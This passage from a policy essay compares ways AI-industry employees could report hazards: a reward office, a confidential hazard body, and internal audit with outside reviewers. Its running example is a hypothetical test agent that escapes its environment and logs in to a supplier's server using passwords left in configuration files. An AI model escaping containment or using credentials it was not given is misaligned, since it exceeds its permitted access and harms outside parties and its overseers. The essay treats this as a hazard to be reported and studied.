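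The figure for anonymity is the least reliable, because a whistleblower who stays anonymous is less likely to appear on a list of famous ones. A newer collection from AIWI covers insiders at AI and large technology companies, and 16 of its 22 accounts are anonymous. AIWI works with people who want confidentiality, so its collection probably overrepresents anonymous whistleblowers.

### A government office that pays rewards

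Beri and Baker use their findings to design a central office like the SEC's, which would receive and investigate tips from the whole industry. It would suit an employee who has evidence that her company broke the law. Take the version of the 3 March case in which a technician is injured, and suppose the engineer knows that her company has decided not to report it. Her tip would go through these steps:

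1. She submits it through a lawyer or an anonymous website and says where the records are.
2. Staff check whether it describes a violation and whether the company has already reported the injury.
3. Investigators demand the logs and question the people involved.
4. If the evidence is good enough, the government seeks a penalty.
5. After the company has paid, the office gives her a share.

Their ten recommendations would:

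- pay whistleblowers a large share of the penalty, and set penalties high enough to outweigh what a company gains by breaking the law;
- forbid retaliation, and offer witness protection to people who face threats of violence;
- accept anonymous tips, and protect whistleblowers' identities from hackers;
- give the office enough staff and money to process tips well;
- publicise the office, show that it is effective, and possibly add a body that advises potential whistleblowers.

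The 30 cases provide little evidence about whether rewards work, because only four of the whistleblowers used a legal process that could have paid them. Beri and Baker rely instead on economic theory, a review of experiments and the SEC's record. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) reports that the SEC has awarded more than $2.2 billion to more than 444 people since 2012.

The SEC pays whistleblowers 10–30% of a penalty, but only if the penalty is above $1 million. Under the same rule, a whistleblower who reported a single concealed incident under California's SB 53 would get nothing, because the maximum penalty is exactly $1 million. Without the SEC's minimum, a 30% share would still be only $300,000, much less than the nearly $2 million that one OpenAI researcher risked in 2024 by refusing to sign an exit agreement. But if a company with annual revenue of $20 billion were fined 3% of it,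 a 10% share would be $60 million. Rewards for AI whistleblowers therefore depend on much larger penalties than California's.

Paying a share of the penalty also gives employees little reason to warn early. An engineer who gets an unsafe test stopped before anyone is hurt earns nothing, because there is no penalty to share, but could become rich by waiting until somebody is injured. Moral motives were common in the study, so few people may be that calculating. Still, an office that wanted early warnings would have to pay fixed sums for confirmed hazards or rely on motives other than money.

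Rewards can also attract worthless tips. Beri and Baker reply that false tips do little damage to compliance as long as they rarely succeed, but staff still have to read them. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 financial year and rewarded 47 people. If the 30 to 50 staff that Beri and Baker mention had handled that many tips, each would have had two or three every working day. An AI office would receive far fewer, but each tip might take much longer to assess.

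Senator Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would not create such an office or pay rewards. A bill on a related subject, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, would pay people whose information leads to large fines for export-control violations, according to Congress.wiki's *Stop Stealing Our Chips Act*. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, propose strengthening Grassley's bill with fines for retaliation of up to 1% of a company's worldwide revenue and explicit protection for employees' equity and visa status. For an engineer whose savings are in company shares and whose visa depends on her job, these protections could matter more than an uncertain reward years later.

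### A body that collects hazards but cannot punish

Many serious risks are not yet illegal, as Sayidali and colleagues point out, and a reward office can do little about them. A confidential hazard body could take reports of these risks. The usual model is NASA's aviation reporting system, which Bommasani and colleagues cite as an example of using confidentiality to encourage reports.

This body would be well suited to the original version of the 3 March case, in which the agent logs in to a supplier's server and hurts nobody. The engineer reports the login on 25 March. An analyst calls her to ask how the agent got out, then removes the names of the engineer, her employer and the supplier. The analyst searches older reports and finds two from other developers whose agents also used passwords left in configuration files. In April the body tells every developer what to look for, and it later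 publishes a general lesson.

The developers must then act on the alert. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends that organisations deploying AI make near misses easy to report and have set routines for turning them into new tests, changed policies and better guidance for operators. A hazard body could supply the reports but could not make a company adopt the routines.

The channel would also need to be independent. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) draws on aviation to argue that reporting should be separate from liability, and that operators, regulators and investigators should be separate institutions. Otherwise, Ansari argues, operators tend to suppress reports or regulators politicise them. NIST has some advantages as a host, since it has technical staff, cannot punish AI companies and already invites them to share control incidents. But it belongs to the Commerce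 Department, which would receive mandatory incident reports under Anthropic's draft bill. If the department also enforced the reporting requirement, employees might reasonably doubt that NIST would keep their reports separate.

The immunity in the Defend Trade Secrets Act covers only reports of suspected violations of the law. An engineer who reports a hazard may not suspect a violation, so she could be sued if her report revealed how her company builds its tests. Congress would have to extend the immunity to hazard reports and specify whether a company could obtain those reports in court.

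Such a body would be a poor place to report a deliberate cover-up, because it could not demand records or stop a test, and a general alert would not correct a dishonest manager. It would need a published rule for passing evidence of crimes or imminent danger to the authorities, so that employees knew the limits of confidentiality before they reported anything.

### Company channels with an independent check

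The quickest way to stop a dangerous test is to tell someone inside the company who can stop it. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, suggests internal audit as a contact point for whistleblowers. An internal audit team examines how well a company manages its risks and reports to the board instead of senior management. Schuett argues that this reporting line makes the team more trustworthy than other departments, while sensitive information stays inside the company.

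If the engineer goes to internal audit on 24 March, an auditor can read the log that afternoon and ask the people running the test to pause it. If they refuse, the auditor can take the matter to the board. The auditor can also advise her on protecting herself. An outside reviewer might visit once a year and check a random sample of closed cases to see whether the company made the fixes it reported.

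Schuett warns that senior managers often find informal ways to influence internal audit, and that few people know both auditing and AI. He also concedes that internal auditors do not typically receive whistleblowers' reports. An auditor who cannot tell an escaped agent from a faulty network connection may have to ask the team that ran the test, which has the most reason to play down the incident.

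*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) notes that employees may tell an outside reviewer about problems they have kept from upper management, but warns that they may also censor themselves. One arrangement the paper considers would pair a large accounting firm with a firm that evaluates AI models, combining auditing experience with knowledge of AI.

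Korbak, Wang and Balesni, the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October, describe what can go wrong when the rules for talking to reviewers are unclear. In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they write that OpenAI was still developing its policies while outsiders investigated the Hugging Face breach. They ask the company to set out how staff may work with external safety organisations. OpenAI disputes their account but said it agreed with their recommendations, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). A written rule that staff may answer any question from a named reviewer would remove much of the doubt.

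Reviewers' staff need protection too. Gitau and colleagues point out that Grassley's bill would not cover an evaluator's employee who accuses a developer she is evaluating, because she does not work for the developer. They propose covering anyone a developer has given access to a non-public system under a written agreement. US law already protects employees of federal contractors in a similar way.

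The strongest objection to company channels is that companies control them. Koch et al. (2026) argue in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that a company under a voluntary regime will share what it wants and hide the rest. The objection is weaker if the law requires independent reviews of the channels and the reviewer reports serious failures to a regulator. According to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, the FRONTIER Act would require independent verification organisations to review frontier developers. Lawmakers could add employee channels to what those organisations check.

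### Where an employee should go

The designs suit different concerns, and a country could have all three.

| Concern | Most useful recipient | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A test running now has an open route to the internet | Internal audit | It can reach the people able to stop the test today |
| An agent used a common weakness to get out, and the company has fixed it | Hazard body | Other developers may have the same weakness |
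| The company concealed an injury it had to report | Government office | It can demand records and seek a penalty |
| Managers repeatedly close safety reports without investigating | Outside reviewer, then the government office | A reviewer can compare many cases |

An employee may not know which of these describes her situation, so the advice in Beri and Baker's proposal would be useful. AIWI's *Third Opinion* already offers something similar. An insider submits a question through an anonymous tool, without having to reveal confidential information, and AIWI finds independent experts to answer it. According to *Launching Third Opinion*, AIWI shares questions only with people she has agreed to. The service can help her judge whether a model's behaviour is alarming, but it cannot inspect the logs. She also has to describe the problem precisely enough to get a useful answer without revealing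 her employer's secrets.

### Small teams

Removing the name from a report protects a pilot's identity much better than an AI researcher's, because thousands of crews fly similar routes but only a handful of companies run tests with the most advanced agents. An unusual detail may identify the company, then the team. The company can check who opened a particular log in the days before a regulator called. Beri and Baker also describe the industry as tight-knit, so a whistleblower may lose friends and future employers as well as her job.

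A hazard body could hold back the details of an event until it had similar reports from at least three companies. This works for common problems but could delay the most valuable warning, about something that has happened only once. It would be better to send all developers, including the reporter's company, the same short instruction at once without describing the event. For example, the instruction could be to search for agents using passwords they were not given.

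Internal audit is least able to promise anonymity, because managers know who works on each test. Its one advantage is that auditors who routinely review test logs can include the relevant log in their next review and report the event as their own finding. This protects the engineer who disclosed the event only if such reviews were already happening.

### Licences, secrets and logs

Aviation regulators can encourage pilots to report incidents by agreeing not to act against their licences. This approach does not fully carry over to AI, because engineers have no such licence. They risk dismissal by their employers and lawsuits over confidential information. A government body can offer immunity only from penalties the government controls, so protecting engineers who report would require a law restricting what employers can do.

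Protection from punishment matters most for people who helped cause the problem. Between 20% and 33% of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's study were complicit in the wrongdoing. An engineer who left a test network open by mistake may be the only person who knows, and a reward for exposing a violation would not make it safe for her to admit the mistake. Her employer can promise not to punish honest mistakes that staff report promptly, as many airlines do. An outside reviewer could check whether the employer keeps that promise.

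The company channel also best protects trade secrets and dangerous technical detail, since the information can stay inside the company. Outside reviewers add some risk. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. They suggest reading rooms for sensitive documents, records of which files a reviewer opens, and limits on what each reviewer can see. A government office would need similar precautions. Protecting information would be hardest for the hazard body, because it exists to share information, and a description of how an agent escaped could help an attacker.

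A company also has the easiest access to logs and to people who can read them. An outside body would have to hire such people or borrow them from evaluation organisations. The engineer should not have to copy the log, because copying it could break the law or her contract. If she supplies the date, the name of the test and the log's location, investigators with legal powers can ask for the log, provided the company was required to preserve it. The hazard body has no such powers and would depend on her description.

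### Joining employees' reports to companies' reports

An agency that receives reports from both companies and employees first has to recognise when two reports describe the same event. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) deals with automatically linking new reports to incidents already in the AI Incident Database, but confidential reports may be harder to match than press coverage. A company might write that an agent "accessed a third-party system during testing in early March", while the engineer writes that it logged in to a supplier's server on 3 March. Software could suggest the match, but a person would have to confirm it.

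A hazard body has to match reports before it removes the identifying details. It could then keep a case number and a few neutral facts, such as the month and the type of target, and destroy the rest. If it sent even these facts to the regulator, it would have to tell employees in advance.

If no company report matches, the government office has to ask about the event without revealing that an employee described it. A letter asking about a login on 3 March would expose her. The office could instead require every developer to list all contacts between test agents and outside systems over a quarter. Such requests hide a tip well only if they are routine. If a developer already receives four a year and a tip prompts a fifth that looks the same, a manager who guesses that a tip prompted a particular request has a one in five chance of being right.

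This approach would require the legal power to demand such lists without first alleging a violation, and it would create work for companies that had done nothing wrong. It is also slow, so if people are in immediate danger, the office may have to ask about the event directly. It should warn the employee first if it can.

If the company's answer omits the login, the office has evidence that the company's records are incomplete or that the company is hiding something, and can ask for the logs. If the answer includes the login, the office can compare the company's account with the engineer's without mentioning the engineer in the file.

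An employee who reports an incident also needs to hear what happened to her report. An anonymous website can give her a case number and a password, so that the office handling the report can leave questions and replies for her without knowing who she is. The office could tell her whether the company had already reported the incident, whether an investigation was open, and why it closed the case. The law would have to allow this, because even confirming that the company filed a report discloses something about a confidential document. But knowing that the company had reported the incident may spare her from taking a further risk to reveal something the government already knows. If the company hadn't reported it, she could decide whether to send more evidence or go elsewhere.
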